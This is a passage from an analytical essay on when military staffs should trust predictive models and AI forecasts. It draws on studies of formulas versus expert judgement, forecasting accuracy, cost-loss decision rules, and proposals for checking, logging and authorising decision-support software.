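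Critics offer speed as part of the explanation. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, which leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But if checking each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets against a recent image took ten minutes (an invented figure), the whole list would have taken about 170 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Staff could also have begun before the war, since the school was already on a target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

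If Press TV's account is right, the officers responsible got feedback within hours, far sooner than anyone can for a forecast of how a war will end. But as long as the findings stay secret, officers in other headquarters who use the same kind of records can learn only from news reports.

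## When to follow a model's prediction

Officers rarely collect enough results to learn how accurate a model of war is, but they still have to decide whether to follow it. If they reject its forecast, they must rely on someone's judgement, which also comes from a handful of wars, and hardly anyone records how often that judgement is right. The case for following the model begins with fields where researchers did keep such records.

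### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace these comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners on parole. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime and the number of earlier sentences, and counted how many pointed to success. Three prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at identifying prisoners who would succeed but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

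In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. After a statistical error in one study was corrected, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in all of them. By 1996 there were 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job training and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted a win when the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were roughly even, although the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies. The experts' experience and professional training made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

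People seem to be better at making observations than at combining them into a prediction. In a 1941 study of psychiatric patients, a formula gave fixed weights to 30 facts, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions. It identified 85 per cent of the patients who would not improve after electroshock treatment, while the hospital's staff, discussing the same patients in conference, identified 49 per cent. A formula could similarly include an intelligence officer's rating of enemy morale.

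Experts often reply that they can see what the formula misses, and sometimes they can. In Meehl's classic example, a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone should override the formula in that case, but experts too often believe they have found such an exception. Suppose an expert and a formula answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the expert overrides the formula on 20 of them. Their other 80 answers are identical, so if the formula scores higher overall, the expert must have been wrong on most of the 20.

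Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Some disagreements arise because the expert has noticed something special, and many more may arise because the expert weighs the same facts inconsistently. Good overrides could be hidden among the bad ones, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They recommend overriding the formula only in clear cases, such as a broken leg, where anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it affects walking. A photograph showing that the enemy's only bridge is down is also a clear case. A general's feeling that the enemy commander is cautious is not, because the general may be wrong about the caution or its effect.

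Experts on politics have done no better. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes about 29,000 predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 284 experts, on questions such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The experts had difficulty beating simple statistical models. The average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. That rule resembles the baselines in the VIEWS contest, so a conflict forecast that beats its baseline may well be better than the average expert's.

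Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that statements about world affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When participants gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. The average score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of participants did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. The participants who were most certain tended to be the least accurate.

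These were quick answers to a survey, and finished intelligence work can err the other way. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that were consistently too cautious. The case for preferring a model is therefore stronger against an officer's first impression than against an estimate that analysts have spent weeks on.

### Where that evidence runs out

Most of these studies concern frequent events whose outcomes somebody can check. Critics often object that a formula from elsewhere may not fit the local clinic. Grove and Meehl answer that the clinic can count hits and misses and judge the formula after a few hundred cases. They also assume that the clinic has no reason to think its patients are extremely unlike everyone else's. A general will not see a few hundred invasions, and often has good reasons to think the coming war is unlike the earlier ones.

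Forecasting tournaments have a similar limit. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, answered questions about events more than a month and less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That range would have excluded a war with a 2 per cent chance of starting. The evidence that AI systems nearly match professional forecasters also comes mostly from questions that are resolved soon.

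None of this shows that the general's judgement is better than the model's. Studies of parole can't show which would better predict whether a government will surrender, and nobody has data on enough surrenders to find out. Lack of data harms both, though in different ways. The general can learn more from each past case, but the model applies the same weights every time and doesn't get tired or frightened.

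Giving every factor equal weight may help when the next war is somewhat different from the last. Weights that fit one population closely often fit another badly. Grove and Meehl report that when the best weights for the two differ a lot, an equal-weight formula usually does better in the new population than the fitted one. A staff could therefore try a short checklist alongside a finely tuned model, with one point each for factors such as control of the air, fresh reserves and secure supply. This works only if the same factors still matter and push in the same direction, so it won't help if drones decide the battle and the checklist leaves them out.

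A staff can reasonably follow a model by default on questions where hundreds of its predictions have been checked against results, such as how many trucks will break down next week. It should override the model only when it knows a decisive fact the model doesn't account for. On whether an enemy government will give in, the staff should treat both the model's prediction and the general's judgment as weak evidence, and look for a plan that works tolerably if both are wrong.

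### Prediction and judgement

A commander with a perfect forecast would still have to decide what to do. *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a Brookings essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information, such as where the enemy's reserves are or whether they will move. *Judgement* means deciding how much each possible result matters, such as how many of one's own soldiers' lives a town is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machines make prediction easier, the need for human judgement grows, because someone must decide what to do with each new prediction.

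They sort military tasks by the amount of data and the difficulty of the judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with errors in targeting |
| Difficult aims | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a good machine prediction gives the enemy a reason to change its strategy. An army that relies on software to find tanks may soon face an enemy that stops using tanks and instead tries to divide the army's alliance, for example with disinformation.

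The bottom right cell of the table is less certain than it looks. Where data are sparse and aims are disputed, a person who can answer for the aims should set them, but that person won't necessarily predict better than the machine. For example, a president may have every right to decide that a province is worth 5,000 lives but be wrong about whether losing that many will win it.

Grove and Meehl responded to a related mistake by clinicians who objected that their job was to change patients' behaviour, not to predict it. Choosing a treatment means predicting that it will make a good result more likely. A commander who says that war is about will and leadership is likewise predicting what those qualities can achieve.

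Judging how good or bad each outcome would be also takes effort. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, model a choice between a safe action, which has the same value whatever happens, and a risky one, whose value depends on the state of the world. The decision-maker has to think through each possible state to find out what the risky action would be worth in it. A staff that has spent a week refining the probability of success and an hour on the consequences of failure has probably divided its time badly.

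### The Clausewitzian objection

Another worry is that commanders will lose the ability to judge at all. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to quickly see the essential point of a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers develop this ability by making decisions themselves, and that AI takes away the practice. They describe three dangers: officers may defer to the machine, everyone may overlook the same things because they use similar systems ("algorithmic monoculture"), and political choices may be hidden inside software.

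The strongest of these arguments is that software can contain hidden political choices. Software that ranks ways of striking a missile launcher has to weigh destroying the launcher against harming people who live nearby. A programmer who sets that weight makes a political decision, and the commander who picks the top option may not know it. The software should show the weights and let an accountable officer change them.

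The argument about practice depends on the kind of decision. Officers who move battalions in training find out the same day whether they misjudged how long the move would take, so practice can make them better. No officer gets regular practice at predicting whether a government will collapse, and Friedman's results suggest that confidence grows without such practice. Intuition about such questions may not be a skill that AI could erode. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were plainly wrong, while the West Point cadets described earlier followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time.

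Officers still need to be able to command when the network fails. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, officers whose job is to challenge the machine's advice, and procedures that work without it. Officers can also write down their own estimate before they see the model's, which keeps them in practice and produces a record for comparing the two.

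### How likely is likely enough

Suppose intelligence suggests an enemy may fire missiles at an air base this month. The commander can move the aircraft to smaller airfields, at a loss of 1 unit in fuel, wear and missed training. If the missiles come and the aircraft are still there, the loss is 20 units. Assume moving them would prevent the entire 20-unit loss.

Moving costs *C* whether or not the attack comes. Staying costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Moving is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *C*, which means when

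*p* > *C* / *L*

The threshold here is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A commander who waits until he or she is fairly sure of an attack would lose far more on average than one who moves when the probability of an attack is 6 per cent.

Averages matter even for a decision a commander will make only once, though some officers object that they don't. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers. One has a single live round in six chambers and the other has five. It would be absurd to say that the choice doesn't matter because he will play only once. If losing the aircraft would be worse than their price suggests, because the country could not fight on without them, the commander should use a larger *L*.

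Suppose the model gives a 6 per cent chance of attack. It learned from few cases, and the modellers think the true figure could be between 1 and 15 per cent.

| True chance of attack | Average cost of staying | Cost of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | Stay |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1 | Move |
| 15% | 3 | 1 | Move |

The 6 per cent estimate is above the threshold, but the range extends below it. A commander could average over the range, but the result depends on how they weight it. If 1 per cent and 15 per cent seem equally plausible, the average is 8 per cent and the aircraft should move. If 1 per cent seems three times as plausible as 15, the average is 4.5 per cent and they should stay. The model has no data for choosing between these weightings, so the commander has to use their own judgment.

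More intelligence is valuable in this position. Suppose the two figures, 1 per cent and 15 per cent, are equally plausible and a reconnaissance flight could reveal which is right. Without the flight, the commander's best choice is to move, at a loss of 1 unit. With it, the commander stays if the chance is 1 per cent, at an average loss of 0.2, and moves if it is 15 per cent, at a loss of 1. The average loss with the flight is therefore 0.6, so the flight is worth up to 0.4 units, provided the commander gets the result before the missiles arrive.

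Small, partial precautions can be worth taking across the whole range of probabilities. Suppose that keeping crews beside fuelled aircraft causes a loss of 0.1 units but would save half the aircraft, worth 10 units, by letting them take off on warning. The average saving is 10*p*, so the precaution breaks even at 1 per cent, the bottom of the range, and is worthwhile everywhere above it. It also makes the decision to move the aircraft less urgent. Only 10 units are still at risk, so moving the aircraft is worthwhile only above 10 per cent, and the commander can wait for better information.

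A step that the commander can undo is better than an equally effective permanent one, because new information may lead the commander to reverse the decision. For example, a commander can recall deployed aircraft, but a government that blows up its own bridges to slow an invader loses the use of them even if no invasion comes.

### When acting may start the war

The rule so far assumes that the commander's choice does not affect the probability of attack. This assumption is reasonable for a storm but often wrong for an enemy. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and Germany, which saw this as a threat it had to answer, declared war two days later.

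Suppose a government is considering whether to send brigades to its border. An attack on an unprepared army would cost 20 units, and an attack on a prepared one 10. Sending the brigades costs 1. Let *p* be the chance of war if they stay and *q* the chance if they go. With *M* for the cost of a war that finds the army prepared, sending them is better when

*pL* > *C* + *qM*

If *p* is 8 per cent, staying costs 1.6 on average. The table shows the average cost of sending the brigades.

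| Effect on the enemy | Chance of war afterwards | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deters an attack | 2% | 1.2 |
| None | 8% | 1.8 |
| Provokes an attack | 20% | 3 |

Sending the brigades is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of war below 6 per cent. An accurate forecast that war has an 8 per cent chance is not enough to decide whether to send them. The government also has to know how sending them would change that chance, and past wars are a poor guide to this. Governments usually mobilise when war already looks likely, so it is hard to tell from the record whether mobilising made war more likely or was a response to the danger. The same problem arises with sanctions.

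A pre-emptive attack is the extreme case, because it makes war certain. With the same figures, attacking first would mean a loss of 1 + 10 = 11 units, which is less than the expected loss from waiting only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 55 per cent. The KGB's RYAN program, whose danger line was reportedly tied to a pre-emptive Soviet strike, could not have justified an estimate that high, because there were no surprise nuclear attacks to test it on.

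These calculations favour preparations that would not look like an attack. Concrete shelters, spare parts and extra repair crews make an attack less damaging without threatening anyone. But the other side doesn't always see the difference. For example, the KGB included blood drives in its list of signs of a coming attack.

### Checks on the forecast itself

A staff should first ask how much better the model is than a very simple rule. Such a rule once ranked ahead of all thirteen teams in the VIEWS contest, and a vendor who can't show a similar comparison has given no evidence of the model's skill. The comparison has to cover the question the staff is asking, because a model that forecasts ongoing wars well may be no use for predicting new ones.

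The number of comparable past cases should appear next to every probability. If a model gives a river crossing a 75 per cent chance because three of four similar crossings succeeded, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. An officer who sees "three of four" will probably treat the figure with more care than one who sees only "75%". Each operation must be counted only once, even if it takes up several rows in the data.

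It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An actuary could look up white men aged 75, then add a damaged heart valve, which raises the figure, then a daily five-mile walk, which lowers it. Each figure is correct for its group, so the probability depends on which group the actuary chooses. Insurers have so many customers that even narrow groups remain large. A staff planning a river crossing may have forty loosely similar cases and only four close ones, and it should look at the estimates from both groups.

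Software can also check whether a new situation resembles its training data. For example, it can measure how far the new case lies from the nearest past ones and decline to answer beyond some limit, a practice engineers call *abstention*. This check would flag the flooded delta in the earlier example of tank battles, but not a regime shift. Probasco and colleagues recommend testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the systems perform well or badly, which gives engineers a basis for setting the limit.

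Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a program is right on 90 of 100 easy cases and 50 of 100 hard ones. It is 70 per cent accurate if it answers everything and 90 per cent accurate if it declines the hard ones. For the same reason, Grove and Meehl left out of their count some studies in which experts could refuse difficult cases while the formula had to answer them all. A buyer should ask how often a program abstains as well as how often it is right. In a new kind of war, a program that abstains when it is unsure might decline most of the questions that matter. If the staff then turns to a general's intuition, the lack of precedents will be a problem there too.

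Comparing several models' answers helps because disagreement shows that the result depends on how the model was built. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose five models are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and all five agree, they are right about 98.6 per cent of the time. If they are effectively copies, they always agree and are still right only 70 per cent of the time. Language models learn from much the same books and articles, so they are somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. This is the practical danger of what Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call monoculture. Agreement among a combat model, a language model and an experienced analyst who share few sources is better evidence than agreement among five chatbots.

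It takes a minute to check a prediction by asking the question in both directions. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The answers to such pairs should total 100 per cent, but they averaged 110, and 244 of 280 pairs totalled more than 100. People evidently find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false. Friedman suggests that this contributed to the American error in 2002, when analysts asked whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for nuclear centrifuges. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. Language models can be inconsistent too, as GPT-5.4 was in its forecasts about Iran. When answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but a prediction can pass this check and still be wrong.

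### Keeping a record

Even with these checks, commanders need a record of how the forecasts turned out. A useful entry contains the date, the exact question, the probability, the model version, the officer's own estimate and, later, the result. Without the exact question, people can reinterpret a failed forecast as nearly right. Probasco and colleagues point out that decision support systems already store data, so logging their use should be routine.

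A log of predictions about major operations fills up far too slowly to test a model, as the earlier calculations showed. Staffs can fill it faster by recording smaller predictions that can be checked within days, such as when a convoy will arrive or how many shells a brigade will use. There is some evidence that these are a reasonable substitute when testing people. Friedman found officials overconfident about present facts and even more so about future events, so testing them on easily checked questions reveals a fault that also affects their forecasts. There is no similar reason to think that software that predicts fuel use well will predict surrender well.

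Friedman also found that people improve quickly. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), but they would still have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. Each official took the survey only once, so the study does not show whether the improvement lasted.

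### Rules for using the software

Probasco and colleagues also recommend that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and be able to withdraw that authorisation when conditions change. They compare this with the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last defence against missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The Patriot crews of 2003 show why such limits matter, as they routinely left their system on automatic while many friendly aircraft were flying. Similarly, a commander could allow a casualty model for planning hospital beds but forbid it for deciding whether to attack. The rule fails if nobody notices that conditions have changed, so it works best with a named event that ends the authorisation, such as the enemy's first use of a new weapon.

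Operators should qualify through classroom study and practice, and those who work on lethal decisions should also take formal exams. Probasco and colleagues give the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, as an early example. Training can teach an officer which questions a system suits and how it tends to fail, but not how accurately it predicts something that has never happened. A qualification may also be out of date after the model is updated.

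One proposal is to recertify units often, perhaps continuously, and send their performance figures to data scientists and test specialists. This suits a changing war better than a single peacetime approval, because it could reveal that a jamming prediction has stopped working. But most certification has to take place in exercises, where people script the enemy's behaviour. A unit can show there that it uses the software properly, but this doesn't establish that the software would predict a real enemy's behaviour correctly.

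Finally, each unit would have an officer responsible for AI who documents errors, and the armed forces would keep a central collection of reports and publish some of them. After the strike on the school in Minab, other headquarters have had to learn from the news, and these reports would address that problem. However, units can report only the errors they notice. A wrong label on a building eventually comes to light, but when a model wrongly advises against a good plan, there is no incident to report.

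### Rare events outside war

Predicting suicide is a close parallel in medicine. Researchers have far more cases than military analysts do, but suicide is rare even among people at higher risk. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people accurately overall, but whose "accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero". Models that forecast the onset of war have the same problem.

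Such a model can still be useful if the response takes few resources and does no harm. Under the cost-loss rule, a small increase in risk may justify an extra appointment or a phone call, which would do good even if the alarm were false. Detaining a patient is much harder on the patient and could damage the trust that treatment depends on, so it needs much stronger evidence, just as sending brigades to a border does.

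Child protection is closer to the cases that Meehl studied. Researchers in this field have argued about formulas and professional judgement for some seventy years, and *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* reports that even fairly simple statistical models have consistently been more accurate than professional judgement. Unlike a general, an agency that handles thousands of families can check a tool against its own records, as a clinic can. Some families may hide things from a social worker, but they don't adapt to the agency's tool the way an enemy's staff would adapt to a commander's model.
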